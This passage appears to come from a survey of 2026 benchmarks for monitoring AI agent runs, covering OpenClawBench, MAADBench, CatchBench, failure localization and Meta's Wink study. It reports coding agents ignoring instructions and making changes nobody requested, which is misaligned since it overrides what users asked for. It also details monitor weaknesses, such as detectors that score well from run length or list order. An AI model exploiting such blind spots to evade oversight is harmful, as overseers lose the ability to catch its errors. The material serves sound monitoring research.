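| Silver label: normal | 0 | 255 |

Most of these runs are normal, so high agreement is easy to reach. Labelling every run normal would match the human labels on 275 of the 300 runs, or 91.7%. The silver labels are much better than that, since all 25 anomalies are labelled correctly. But humans labelled 20 of the 45 runs with a silver "anomalous" label as normal, so only 56% of those labels were right.

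If the labels behind the 9.33% contain the same share of false flags, the true figure would be about 5%. The correction is rough, because those labels came from the four-stage process. The gap would still exist, but it would shrink from one passing run in 11 to one in 19.

The 99.6% pass rate across 31,264 runs is surprisingly high for six open models, one with only 9 billion parameters, and the paper's appendix doesn't explain it. A run counts as a pass if a field called `oracle.success` is true, and the authors may have excluded runs that they couldn't match with a result.

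One possible reason is that the tasks are short and easy. The appendix lists 43,750 steps by category, and if that list covers every run, the average run has only 1.4 steps. The check may also be lenient. Some of the hard cases from the human review are replies that open by saying web search is unavailable and then list specific names, "some real and some not". If runs like that pass, the gap is partly due to a weak check. Because only 129 runs failed, "9.33% of successful runs" is almost the same as "9.33% of all runs", and there are few failures to compare with the successes.

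The 9.33% is well below the 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs in which GPT-5 found at least one fault. The agents, tasks and definitions all differ, so neither result gives a general rate for how often successful runs contain a problem.

### The fine-tuned detector and the instructions it learned

To show how the labels can be used, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 9,809 labelled runs. They compared it on the test set with GPT-5.4 and with Gemma 3 without fine-tuning. According to the silver labels, 14.8% of the test runs were anomalous.

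| Detector | Recall | Runs flagged | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.813 | 18.2% | 0.660 | 7% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.813 | 41.6% | 0.289 | 35% | 0.426 |
| Untrained Gemma 3 | 0.813 | 49.8% | 0.241 | 44% | 0.372 |

The false-positive rates follow from the other columns. Precision can be worked out in the same way, which is a useful check when a study reports only how often a detector raises a flag:

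precision = recall × share of anomalous runs / share of flagged runs

For the fine-tuned model this gives 0.813 × 0.148 / 0.182 = 0.66, which matches the reported figure.

All three detectors caught 318 of the 391 anomalies, so the fine-tuned model's lead of 0.302 in F1 over GPT-5.4 comes entirely from fewer false alarms. The lead may reflect familiarity with FullTax's conventions rather than a better understanding of what agents do. These conventions determine, for example, whether an agent may answer from memory or assume a default that the user didn't specify. The fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples of them, while GPT-5.4 received only a short instruction and had to guess.

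*OpenClawBench* includes an experiment that tests this explanation. Its authors added the full labelling guide to the prompt and scored detectors against the human labels on the 300 checked runs:

| Detector | F1 without the guide | F1 with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 0.448 | 0.750 |
| MiniMax-M3, untrained | 0.303 | 0.704 |
| Kimi-K3, untrained | 0.345 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 0.286 | 0.557 |
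| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 0.284 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 0.557 | 0.600 |

With the guide, GPT-5.4 matched the F1 that the fine-tuned model had reached without it, and raised false alarms on 32 of the 275 normal runs, down from 101. Two other untrained models scored higher than the fine-tuned one, although the sample is too small to rank them reliably. So most of the fine-tuned model's original lead came from knowing the rules. Fine-tuning is still useful, because the untrained Gemma 3 gained almost nothing from reading the guide, and a company may want a small model it can run itself.

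Two further choices probably favoured the fine-tuned model. The team used the silver test set to help choose how long to train, and acknowledges that this may make the result optimistic. The team also split the data by run rather than by task, although all six backbones worked on the same pool of BFCL tasks, so the detector may have trained on one model's attempt at a task and been tested on another model's attempt at the same task.

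When the team trained the detector without any GPT-OSS-20B runs, its F1 on that model's runs fell only from 0.793 to 0.767, which is good evidence that it can transfer to a new backbone. But the other five models had probably attempted the same tasks, and the same labelling model had judged their runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the detector would work on a company's own tasks.

### When annotators disagree

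The two people who checked OpenClawBench gave different verdicts on 22 of the 300 runs. That is a small share of the sample, but there were only 25 anomalies in the final labels. Agreement was generally lower where annotators had more to judge:

| Runs | What annotators decided | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's stock runs | Normal or anomalous under three written rules | Not given | 0.976 |
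| IBM's writing runs | Normal or anomalous under the same rules | Not given | 0.806 |
| OpenClawBench, 300 runs | Normal or anomalous | 92.7% | 0.621 |
| OpenClawBench, 300 runs | Normal or one of five types | 91.3% | 0.560 |
| OpenClawBench, 140 runs chosen to include more rare types | Normal or anomalous | 84.3% | Not given |
| ATBench | Detailed type of failure | 67.3% | Not given |

The two people who labelled OpenClawBench agreed on 92.7% of runs, but their kappa is only 0.621 because, given how often they called runs anomalous, they would have agreed on about 81% by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's silver labels have a kappa of about 0.68 against the final human labels, so by this measure the model agreed with the final labels about as well as the two humans agreed with each other.

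*ATBench* (2026) uses synthetic runs but reports the same problem. It attributes models' low scores partly to types of failure that are close in meaning.

Some disputed cases in OpenClawBench show why the disagreement is hard to remove. In one, an agent has to calculate compound interest. The user doesn't say how often the interest compounds, so the agent assumes once a year and says so. This could be an unresolved ambiguity or competent work. In another, the agent creates a file with a placeholder for missing information and then asks the user for that information. Under the reviewers' rules, this is an anomaly because the file already exists, but a different team could reasonably decide otherwise.

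The location of an error is also open to dispute. Suppose the shop's agent fetches the wrong order at step 2 and pays the refund at step 4. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* describes the label in Who&When as the first decisive error, which would be step 2. *CoEvo-RSI* describes the same label as the point at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, which would be step 4. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, another hand-labelled collection, which has 115 failed runs and also marks the first unrecoverable step. A monitor that gives the same answer on both collections could be right on one and wrong on the other. AgentProcessBench (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses the quality of individual steps.

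When annotators label by consensus, as in Who&When, each run gets a single label that doesn't show how doubtful the choice was. The benchmark in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* instead accepts several perspectives on the same failure and includes the annotators' reasons.

Disputed labels matter most when two detectors have similar scores. F1 can be written as:

F1 = 2 × TP / (runs flagged + anomalous runs)

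On the 300 checked runs, another set of predictions from the fine-tuned Gemma 3, the set behind its headline result, caught 21 of the 25 anomalies with 47 flags. GPT-5.4 with the guide caught 22 with 54 flags. Their F1 scores were therefore:

Gemma 3: 2 × 21 / (47 + 25) = 0.583

GPT-5.4: 2 × 22 / (54 + 25) = 0.557

GPT-5.4 raised 32 false alarms and Gemma 3 raised 26, so at least six runs drew a false alarm from GPT-5.4 alone. If the annotators had settled on "anomalous" for just two of those six, GPT-5.4 would have come out ahead:

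Gemma 3: 2 × 21 / (47 + 27) = 0.568

GPT-5.4: 2 × 24 / (54 + 27) = 0.593

The annotators had to settle 22 such verdicts. At this scale, even the choice of software affects the score. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.583 to 0.557 when the team ran it with a different program.

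## Many detectors scored on the same data

On OpenClawBench, GPT-5.4 would have ranked ahead of Gemma 3 if human reviewers had judged two runs differently. Ma and colleagues avoided such disputes in MAADBench by having a program label every step, and then tested 25 detectors on the same steps. CatchBench and a study of simple baselines, also from 2026, make similar comparisons on other runs. These three studies are the best direct evidence on which kinds of detector work better, but each contains high scores that have little to do with recognizing mistakes.

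### Escape rooms with known answers

The agents in MAADBench solve puzzles in a simulated escape room. An observer looks for clues and instruments, a clue solver works out the clues, and an item manager adjusts the instruments. In the hardest rooms, a planner also decides which puzzle to tackle next, because a bad choice can permanently lock the others.

In one easy room, the observer has to tell a real clue from a fake one. The real clue contains two short Python programs, and the clue solver has to work out that they return 16. The rules require adding a million to that number. The observer then has to choose between a thermometer that reads 88°C and a fake that reads −218°C in a comfortable room. The item manager adds 1,000,016 to 88, and the observer checks whether the puzzle is solved.

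The program that creates a room also stores the right answer for each of these steps, which Ma and colleagues call actions. An action is anomalous if its output differs from the stored answer. The labels are therefore exact and take almost no work to produce, but one mistake can cause several anomalies. If the clue solver wrongly answers 17, the item manager will get the wrong reading even if it adds correctly, and both actions count as anomalous. By the same rule, if one agent wrongly gives an order number as 818 and another agent refunds that order, both actions would be anomalous.

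The team created 200 rooms and ran them with five backbones, two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. The resulting 5,200 runs cost $394 in model fees, and anyone can generate new ones when newer models come out. The rooms are hard enough that Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 48% of them and GPT-4.1 solved 17%. To compare detectors, the team used 17,180 actions from runs at temperature 0, of which 19.68% were anomalous.

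### Detectors with more labels did better

The table shows the ROC-AUC of some of the 25 detectors, grouped by supervision level:

| Labels used | Detector | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemma 4 as a judge, four sizes | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| None | Isolation Forest | 0.54 |
| None | Local Outlier Factor | 0.38 |
| Normal cases only | DOMINANT | 0.70 |
| Normal cases only | One-class SVM | 0.60 |
| Normal cases only | Autoencoder | 0.51 |
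| 5% of anomalies | DeepSAD | 0.80 |
| 5% of anomalies | G-Safeguard | 0.80 |
| Six examples in the prompt | Gemma 4 as a judge, four sizes | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| Normal cases and all anomalies | XGBoost | 0.88 |
| Normal cases and all anomalies | Random Forest | 0.86 |
| Normal cases and all anomalies | G-Safeguard | 0.83 |

DOMINANT and G-Safeguard are graph models. DOMINANT, designed for graphs in general, learns to reconstruct a graph's links and the features of its nodes, then flags whatever it reconstructs badly. G-Safeguard comes from security research and looks for compromised agents in a group. DeepSAD, which isn't a graph model, learns to place normal cases close to a central point and the few labelled anomalies far from it.

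The best detector that used all the labels scored 0.28 higher than the best one that used none. Ma and colleagues put the corresponding gap at about 0.20 in ADBench, an older benchmark for tabular data, and conclude that agents' mistakes are unusually hard to find without labels. Local Outlier Factor, which flags cases in sparse regions of the data, did worse than guessing.

Even XGBoost's result is less impressive when its scores are turned into alerts. To calculate F1, the team flagged exactly as many actions as the test set had anomalies, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. For XGBoost, all three are 0.59, so about two in five of its alerts would be false and it would miss about two in five anomalies. A company couldn't set its threshold this way, because it doesn't know in advance how many anomalies there are.

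XGBoost was also better at finding the consequences of a mistake than the mistake itself. In puzzles with several anomalous actions, it caught 67% of the last ones but only 38% of the first ones, which a monitor needs to catch if it is meant to stop an agent early. DOMINANT caught the largest share of first anomalies, at 53%, but only 2% of the last ones.

Detectors' scores also varied between backbones, and were generally higher on DeepSeek-R1's runs than on those of the two GPT models. The scores of the largest Gemma judge, with examples in its prompt, differed by nearly 0.38 between its best and worst backbones. Detectors trained on labelled anomalies varied less, but their training data included runs from all five backbones, so this doesn't show that they could handle a sixth.

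The judges were also much slower. The largest Gemma model took 6.2 hours on one graphics processor, while each detector without an LLM took between 3 and 26 minutes on a different one. That is a long time for a company that monitors every run, especially when the ROC-AUC is only about 0.6.

### Recognizing the kind of action

The anomalies in MAADBench are spread very unevenly over the seven kinds of action. Agents almost always judge correctly whether a puzzle is solved but often get the final reading wrong. The last three columns show each detector's ROC-AUC when it only has to rank actions of the same kind:

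| Action | Share anomalous | XGBoost | DOMINANT | Largest Gemma judge, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the new reading | 42.7% | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Call a unit converter | 37.5% | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Solve the clue | 24.0% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Choose the next puzzle | 13.0% | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Find the instrument | 8.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Find the clue | 3.5% | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
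| Check whether the puzzle is solved | 0.5% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Average of the seven | | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| All actions together | 19.68% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

DOMINANT does worse than guessing, on average, when it ranks actions of a single kind, though it looks useful when all actions are ranked together. Its overall score therefore seems to come from telling one kind of action from another. Gemma, by contrast, is better at finding bad actions within a single kind than its overall score suggests.

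A detector could score very well here using only the kind of each action, without looking for mistakes. Suppose it gives every action the anomaly rate of its kind, so that every new reading gets 0.427 and every final check gets 0.005. If the five kinds that occur in every puzzle are equally common, and the other two are left out, its ROC-AUC would be about 0.82, higher than DeepSAD's and close to G-Safeguard's. Ma and colleagues didn't test such a detector, although their features probably reveal the kind of action through its wording and length.

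XGBoost still averages 0.78 within the seven kinds, so it must have learned something else. The last row of actions is weak evidence because only 0.5% of those checks were anomalous, and XGBoost's score there varied widely between splits.

### Actions from one run in both training and test sets

XGBoost may also have benefited from the way the team divided the data. The team picked 80% of the actions at random for training and kept the other 20% for testing, with about the same share of anomalies in both sets. In describing this split, the team doesn't mention keeping the actions of one run together, so actions from the same run may be in both sets.

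If the team didn't group them, nearly every test action has a close relative in the training data. A puzzle normally has at least five actions. The chance that the other four all end up in the test set as well is only:

0.2⁴ = 0.0016

XGBoost and the other detectors that work on tables of features use inputs that include a numerical summary of everything the agents have written up to the action being scored. Two actions from the same puzzle therefore share much of their text, and they often share a label because mistakes spread. A detector could learn during training that a conversation contains anomalies and then recognize that conversation in the test set.

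This would help the detectors that train on labelled anomalies but not Gemma without examples, so the gap of 0.28 between them may be inflated. Several backbones attempted each room, as with the tasks in OpenClawBench, so only a split by room would show whether it is.

### Monitoring before, during and after a run

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors according to what they are allowed to read. Before a run, a detector can read only the agent's configuration, such as its role and the tools it may use. During a run it can read the trace so far, and afterwards it can read everything. The benchmark has 72 entrants, from simple rules to eleven LLM judges, and covers 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs (376 from SWE-Gym, 660 from τ-bench and 126 failures from Who&When).

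The meaning of "anomaly" depends on the question. Before a run, an anomaly is a permission the agent doesn't need, such as a refund agent's power to delete customer accounts. On SWE-Gym and τ-bench it is a failed run, and on Who&When it is the decisive step. Zhao and colleagues publish 138 comparisons, each with a 95% interval, instead of combining these results into one ranking, and they don't name a winner when the data don't support one.

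The benchmark's most useful results concern its own data.

### Dependency features and run length

In most runs, later steps build on earlier ones. For example, the refund at step 4 of the kettle run uses the order the agent found at step 2. Dependency features describe these links, such as how dense they are. Zhao had reported that using these features along with a run's size helps detect failures, and CatchBench at first seemed to confirm this. On SWE-Gym, a model that used only size had a ROC-AUC of 0.655, and adding dependency features raised it to 0.803.

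But that model could only fit a straight line between size and the risk of failure. Failed runs on SWE-Gym are generally shorter than successful ones, but the risk might, for example, be very high for the shortest runs and then level off. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a spline, which fits a smooth curve.

| | SWE-Gym | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Size only, straight line | 0.655 | 0.616 |
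| With dependency features | 0.803 | 0.662 |
| Gain (95% interval) | +0.147 (0.080 to 0.214) | +0.046 (−0.005 to 0.098) |
| Size only, curve | 0.824 | 0.629 |
| With dependency features | 0.818 | 0.674 |
| Gain (95% interval) | −0.005 (−0.026 to 0.015) | +0.045 (0.008 to 0.083) |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, so they can differ slightly from the differences between the scores shown. On SWE-Gym, the gain from the dependency features disappears once the size model allows a nonlinear relationship. Those features had mostly been making up for a poor model of run size. On τ-bench, where run size predicts failure less well, a small gain remains.

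The team chose the curve after seeing the first results, so it treats the second comparison as exploratory. With a third method, which combined many decision trees, the remaining gain on SWE-Gym was 0.039. The true benefit there could be small or zero, and the original 0.147 can't be taken as evidence that the links matter.

The curve also affects how to interpret the rest of the SWE-Gym results. It scored 0.824 without using any text from the traces, while CatchBench's version of G-Safeguard scored 0.816, calculated the same way.

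Run length affects even the tests meant to measure early warning, in which a detector reads the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a run. The curve still scored 0.794 on SWE-Gym with only the first quarter. But the first quarter of a 40-step run has 10 steps and that of an 80-step run has 20, so the full length can be worked out from the number of steps. A monitor watching a live run wouldn't have this information. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a good score at 25% doesn't amount to a working alarm. On τ-bench, no detector reached 0.70, the team's threshold for a useful warning, even with the whole trace.

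### A perfect score from the order of a list

CatchBench has 1,187 configurations from six sources. A detector has to find the capabilities that go beyond what the task requires. Flagging every capability gives an F1 of 0.601, because 43% of the capabilities are excessive. The best combination of rules did modestly better, scoring 0.654, as did a Llama 3.3 judge, which scored 0.695.

The judge did far better on one source, the configurations from InjecAgent, with an F1 of 0.990. This source might be easy because, as Zhao and colleagues found, the program that collected its configurations always listed the tool the user needed first and the attacker's tools after it. A rule that accepts the first item in each list and flags the rest, without reading any tool names, finds all 510 excessive capabilities with no false alarms, for an F1 of exactly 1.

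The judge may not have used the order of the list, but its score on this source can't show that it understood permissions. On the three sources that LLMs labelled, its F1 ranged from 0.362 to 0.744. Publishing only the average over all six sources would have hidden the problem. Shuffling each list would remove this particular shortcut.

### Five tests for planted faults

Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real runs. In one kind, the agent relies on outdated information, as if it had read the kettle order before someone changed it. In the other, a step loses the earlier information it depends on. Before using such data as evidence, the team required them to pass five tests:

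1. The fault corresponds to a kind of failure that others have documented.
2. A simple method that looks only for signs of the editing can't find the fault.
3. Runs with and without the fault are otherwise similar.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the edited runs contain a real fault.

The first set of planted faults, made in SWE-Gym runs, failed the second test. In an unedited run, a step always links to the latest event that concerns a file. The edit made the step link to an older event, so checking for such links found every planted fault of this kind. The single-agent runs in Who&When Pro that Xu and Gao examined would fail for the same reason, because the last step with reasoning text revealed nearly every error.

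For the second set, the team changed a value in a real τ-bench trace and then rebuilt the links from the edited record. This removed the telltale link but left other problems. Only 6 of the 660 runs had a suitable place for outdated information. The other fault had 2,077 suitable places across 614 runs, and no simple check detected the faults the team planted there. But the team couldn't establish that its checks would have detected a shortcut if there had been one, and it left the first three tests undecided.

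Both sets passed the fourth test but have not passed the fifth, which requires people to review the runs. Zhao and colleagues still publish the scores on these data, but only to help researchers understand how detectors behave. These requirements are stricter than those of the planted-fault studies described earlier. For instance, AgentChaosBench's audit confirms that a fault left a visible sign, but a fault would fail the second test here if that sign was merely a by-product of planting it.

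### Graph detectors that change with the random seed

Some detectors start training from random values, so their scores can change with the random seed. Zhao and colleagues trained four general graph detectors on SWE-Gym with 20 seeds each. One of them, DOMINANT, averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.631 with a standard deviation of 0.164, so one run could easily score 0.50 and the next 0.75 on the same data. The adapted G-Safeguard, which learns from labels, varied by only 0.007 over five seeds.

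This instability affects which detector ranks first. A graph detector called GAAN had the highest single ROC-AUC for detecting failed SWE-Gym runs, 0.850, but its average over 20 seeds was 0.774. Run size also accounts for part of that average, because GAAN gave shorter runs higher anomaly scores. When the team compared only runs of equal size, GAAN's ROC-AUC fell to 0.652. On τ-bench, all four graph detectors averaged between 0.51 and 0.52.

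DOMINANT was much more stable on MAADBench, where its score had a standard deviation of 0.01. So a detector that was stable on someone else's data may not be stable on a researcher's own data.

### Which judge finds the decisive step?

To test localization, Zhao and colleagues had eleven LLM judges identify the decisive step in each of the 126 failed Who&When runs from CaptainAgent's systems. Each judge received the whole run at once, with long steps cut to 1,500 characters.

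| Method | Right step named first | Right step among the first three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 75.4% |
| Trained ranker without an LLM | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Rule based on position only | 15.9% | 51.6% |
| Random choice | 11.9% | 34.6% |

GPT-5.5 leads with 57 correct answers, four more than Claude Opus 4.8. The interval for that difference runs from −4 to +10 percentage points, so the order of the top four could easily change with other runs. When a judge may name three steps, DeepSeek-R1 comes first and GPT-5.5 drops to fifth. A company that wants a short list of steps for an engineer to check might consider the trained ranker, which is almost as good as GPT-5.5 at that task and needs no LLM.

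Newer models did at most slightly better. In two identical tests, GPT-6 Astra named the right step in 47.6% and 50.0% of runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% both times, even though it named a different step in the second test for 9 of the 126 runs.

The instructions given to a judge can matter more than the choice between leading models. Qwen3-32B found 34.9% of the decisive steps when it saw the whole run at once, but 12.7% when it had to search by repeatedly choosing one half of the run. The difference was small for most of the other judges.

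### Rules that never read the run

A localization score means little unless it is compared with the score of a simple guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of the paper's τ-bench runs, always naming the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures. None of the other methods tested did as well on these sets. On the set where the rule scored 96%, a localizer that used the agent's internal signals was right in 12% of cases.

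The rule does well because of how the failures were labeled. Most of these agents failed by giving up. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the failed runs to find the decisive action, meaning the first one that made success impossible, but found one in only 66 of 596 failures by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped. By convention, the label for such a run marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. On the failures with a confirmed decisive action, the rule was hardly better than guessing.

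Some judges also did badly because they were not given this convention. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters identified the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline failures. When Naagarajan and Streif explained where the label goes if an agent gives up, the model reached 85%, still slightly below the 88% of the last-step rule. Giving several judges the labelling guide had a similar effect in OpenClawBench.

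Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's lift instead of its raw accuracy:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

They chose the best rule on one half of the runs and measured it on the other half, so that the rule didn't get an unfair advantage. They tested 30 pairs of a method and a position rule this way, on 14 datasets from five benchmarks. Only six methods, all judges of mathematical solutions, had a clear lift after correction for the number of tests. Some published systems for agents, which they didn't run themselves, also clearly beat the rules.

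GPT-5.5 does well by this standard in CatchBench. Always naming the first step is correct on 15.9% of the same 126 Who&When runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy is about 29 percentage points higher, with an interval from 18 to 41.

### Internal signals against run length

The same study also tests whether monitors can tell failed runs from successful ones. Its main corpus has 660 τ-bench runs by the Llama agent, of which only 64 succeeded. The main detector reads the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model, just before each action. It learns their averages and usual spread from successful runs only, and then measures how unusual each step is:

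z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h_t is the list of d activations at step t, and μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations in successful runs. The detector gives a run the score of its most unusual step. It is a white-box method that needs the model's activations, so a company that rents its model usually can't use it.

| Signal | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
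| Repeated actions | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Mistral judge with 24 billion parameters | 0.433 |

Naagarajan and Streif emphasize the lead of 0.147 over transcript length, but the lead over the number of steps, a stronger baseline, is only 0.071. The activations may also carry some information about length. When the researchers removed the effect of transcript length using a straight-line fit on its logarithm, the score fell to 0.679. CatchBench's results on SWE-Gym suggest that a more flexible fit could lower the score further.

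A text detector's score can also depend on who wrote the customer's side of the conversation. In a related test, the text detector scored 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 when an open model did. The activation detector's score rose from 0.781 to 0.810 with the same change. Any evaluation with simulated customers could have this problem, and few test for it.

The activation detector would still produce many false alerts in ordinary use. With a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one run in 100 did. Those two figures imply a recall of about 63%:

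0.63 × 0.05 / (0.63 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.25

Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

### Comparing the results

MAADBench and CatchBench both give a team with plenty of labels little reason to start with a graph detector. On MAADBench, XGBoost and Random Forest both beat G-Safeguard. On SWE-Gym, G-Safeguard averaged 0.824 and a simple model with hand-made features averaged 0.819, a difference that could be due to chance. The shared result is more convincing because the two benchmarks use different agents, tasks and labels. It would be stronger if MAADBench kept the rooms in its training and test sets separate.

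The benchmarks seem to disagree about how well detectors work without labels. On SWE-Gym, ECOD, a general outlier detector that looks for extreme values in a table of features, scored 0.765, and an adapted form of GUARDIAN, a detector designed for groups of agents, scored 0.767. But on MAADBench, the general outlier detectors did about as well as guessing or worse.

Run length is the most likely explanation. ECOD used the same kinds of features on both of CatchBench's sets of runs, but its score fell from 0.765 on SWE-Gym to 0.555 on τ-bench. Size alone, with the flexible curve, scored 0.824 on SWE-Gym and 0.629 on τ-bench, so ECOD did better on the set where size better predicted failure. In MAADBench, detectors have to judge single actions in a nearly fixed sequence, so run length can't help them identify which action was wrong.

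Other differences could contribute. Half the SWE-Gym runs failed, while a fifth of the MAADBench actions were anomalous, and the two teams didn't use the same outlier detectors. A direct test would be to remove everything related to size from the SWE-Gym features and run ECOD again.

Transcript length also doesn't transfer reliably as a signal between applications. Failed runs were shorter on SWE-Gym, but Naagarajan and Streif found that failed airline runs were longer. Ranking the airline runs by length, with longer runs treated as more suspicious, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.740, so a monitor trained to rank shorter runs as more suspicious would score 0.260 on them. Length barely helped identify failures in their retail runs.

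The evidence on LLM judges is harder to combine. Gemma did poorly at detecting wrong actions in MAADBench, and the Mistral judge did worse than guessing on τ-bench, but neither is a leading model. CatchBench uses much stronger judges to locate errors in runs known to have failed. None of the three studies shows how well the strongest current models separate normal runs from abnormal ones.

### What changes when researchers adapt a detector

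G-Safeguard scored about 0.83 in both benchmarks, which looks like a consistent result. But the two teams tested different versions on different problems.

| | What the graph represents | What the detector has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Original G-Safeguard | Agents and their messages | Compromised agents |
| MAADBench version | Agents in the order they act, with their prompts and messages | Wrong actions |
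| CatchBench version | Steps and the links between them | Failed runs |

The original also cuts off suspicious agents, which the CatchBench version doesn't do. Zhao and colleagues made larger changes to GUARDIAN. Their version still flags what a model reconstructs badly, but it doesn't reconstruct the links between agents or limit how much information passes through the model. GUARDIAN's tie with ECOD therefore shows only that this simplified version did not measurably outperform a general outlier detector. The full system might do better, or it might not work on single-agent coding runs at all.

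Adaptation can also mean testing a detector on a problem it wasn't built for. BlindGuard trains on artificially corrupted examples so that it can recognize unknown attacks on a group of agents. It scored about 0.42 on MAADBench, whose escape rooms contain agents that make mistakes but no attackers. That score is a good reason not to use BlindGuard for ordinary errors, but it doesn't measure how well BlindGuard finds attacks.

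A team that adapts a detector could first run its version on the original data. If that version matches the published score but does badly on the new runs, the new runs are the more likely reason for the low score. If it doesn't match the published score, the adaptation could be the problem.

### Use by other teams

Other researchers have begun to use some of the 2026 collections. Dubey tested a monitor on ATBench, and Xu and Gao used Who&When Pro to look for shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues considered Who&When Pro but left it out because its documentation doesn't record the links between steps. It also doesn't show which failures came from the same original run, so they couldn't treat the failures as independent.

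It is less clear whether anyone outside the original teams has adopted MAADBench or CatchBench. Both papers describe work from September 2026, so others have had little time to publish results. Neither team tested its detectors on the other's data, even though both benchmarks include DOMINANT and G-Safeguard. CatchBench's code and the judges' stored answers are public, so anyone can recalculate the scores without paying for a model. MAADBench's 5,200 labelled runs are also public, so another team could divide them by room and see how much of XGBoost's 0.88 remains.

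## Observations of agents in use

MAADBench and CatchBench test detectors on puzzles and benchmark tasks, where nobody was relying on the agent's work. Runs from agents in real use could show how often things go wrong and which problems a monitor has to find, but companies publish little about them. One of the most detailed accounts is *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of a coding assistant that thousands of developers use.

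### Misbehaviour among Meta's coding agents

The assistant works inside a code editor, where developers can mark its work with "Like" or "Dislike". The team read hundreds of disliked runs and sorted the problems into three classes. In specification drift, the agent ignores instructions or makes changes that nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly loops, such as repeatedly rereading an unchanged file. In a tool call failure, the agent keeps calling a tool incorrectly and doesn't correct itself.

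The team then built LLM classifiers to find these problems in other runs. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with examples from real user complaints, did best of the models they tried. Because the flags would guide later fixes, the team required at least 80% precision. They applied the classifiers to a random sample of runs from five consecutive weeks. The paper's text gives the sample size as 42,920 runs, but its table gives 42,807, which fits the percentages.

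| Misbehaviour | Runs flagged | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not followed | 6,827 | 15.95% |
| Tool call failure | 6,001 | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.62% |
| Loop | 2,232 | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 12,499 | 29.2% |

Nanda and colleagues describe this as misbehaviour in about 30% of runs, but 29.2% is the share that the classifiers flagged. Rearranging the precision formula used for OpenClawBench gives the true share:

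prevalence = share of runs flagged × precision / recall

If 80% of the flagged runs contained a real problem and the classifiers missed nothing, the prevalence would be 23%. If the classifiers found only 60% of the problems, it would be 39%. The team doesn't report recall or any review of the 30,308 unflagged runs. The 80% applies to each classifier separately, so the precision of the combined flags could be lower.

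The classifiers look only for problems that were common in disliked runs. A developer is unlikely to dislike a run because of a fault they haven't noticed, such as the insecure patches that passed their tests in the study by Bai and colleagues. The team acknowledges that its categories don't cover every kind of misbehaviour.

Even at the lowest of these estimates, the activation detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested would have a precision of about 65%, compared with 25% if one run in 20 failed:

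0.63 × 0.23 / (0.63 × 0.23 + 0.10 × 0.77) = 0.65

The comparison isn't entirely fair. A coding agent can loop for a while and still finish its task, so many of Meta's flagged runs may have succeeded.

The mix of problems also varies with the model. The classifiers flagged 13.2% of Claude Opus 4.5 runs for ignoring instructions, compared with 18.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs. Loops were more common with Opus, at 3.6% compared with 2.2%. Developers may have given the two models different work, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a monitor that is good at finding loops would be more useful after a switch from Sonnet to Opus than before it.

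### Testing corrections on live traffic

Wink is also the name of the system Meta built to correct these problems. While the agent works, a second model reads the trace every few steps. If it finds misbehaviour, Wink adds guidance to the conversation. The agent can see this guidance, but the developer can't. In one example, the agent called a tool with the wrong arguments, and Wink told it to run a setup script before the tests.

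The team tested Wink for 15 days by turning it on for half of the live traffic:

| Measure | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% |
| Times a developer stepped in, per session | −4.2% |
| Agent's working time per session | −4.3%, could be chance |

These effects are small, but they are the best evidence in the study that monitoring helped. The other half of the traffic ran without Wink, for comparison, and none of the four measures depends on the monitor's own verdicts.

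The best-known result, that Wink resolves 90% of misbehaviours that need a single intervention, is weaker. It comes from 5,194 runs that all received a correction, so there is no control group, and some of the agents might have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues saw this happen when the guidance arrived late. An LLM judge decided whether each agent had recovered by reading the 15 steps after the correction. When people checked tens of the judge's "recovered" and "not recovered" verdicts, precision was about 86%.

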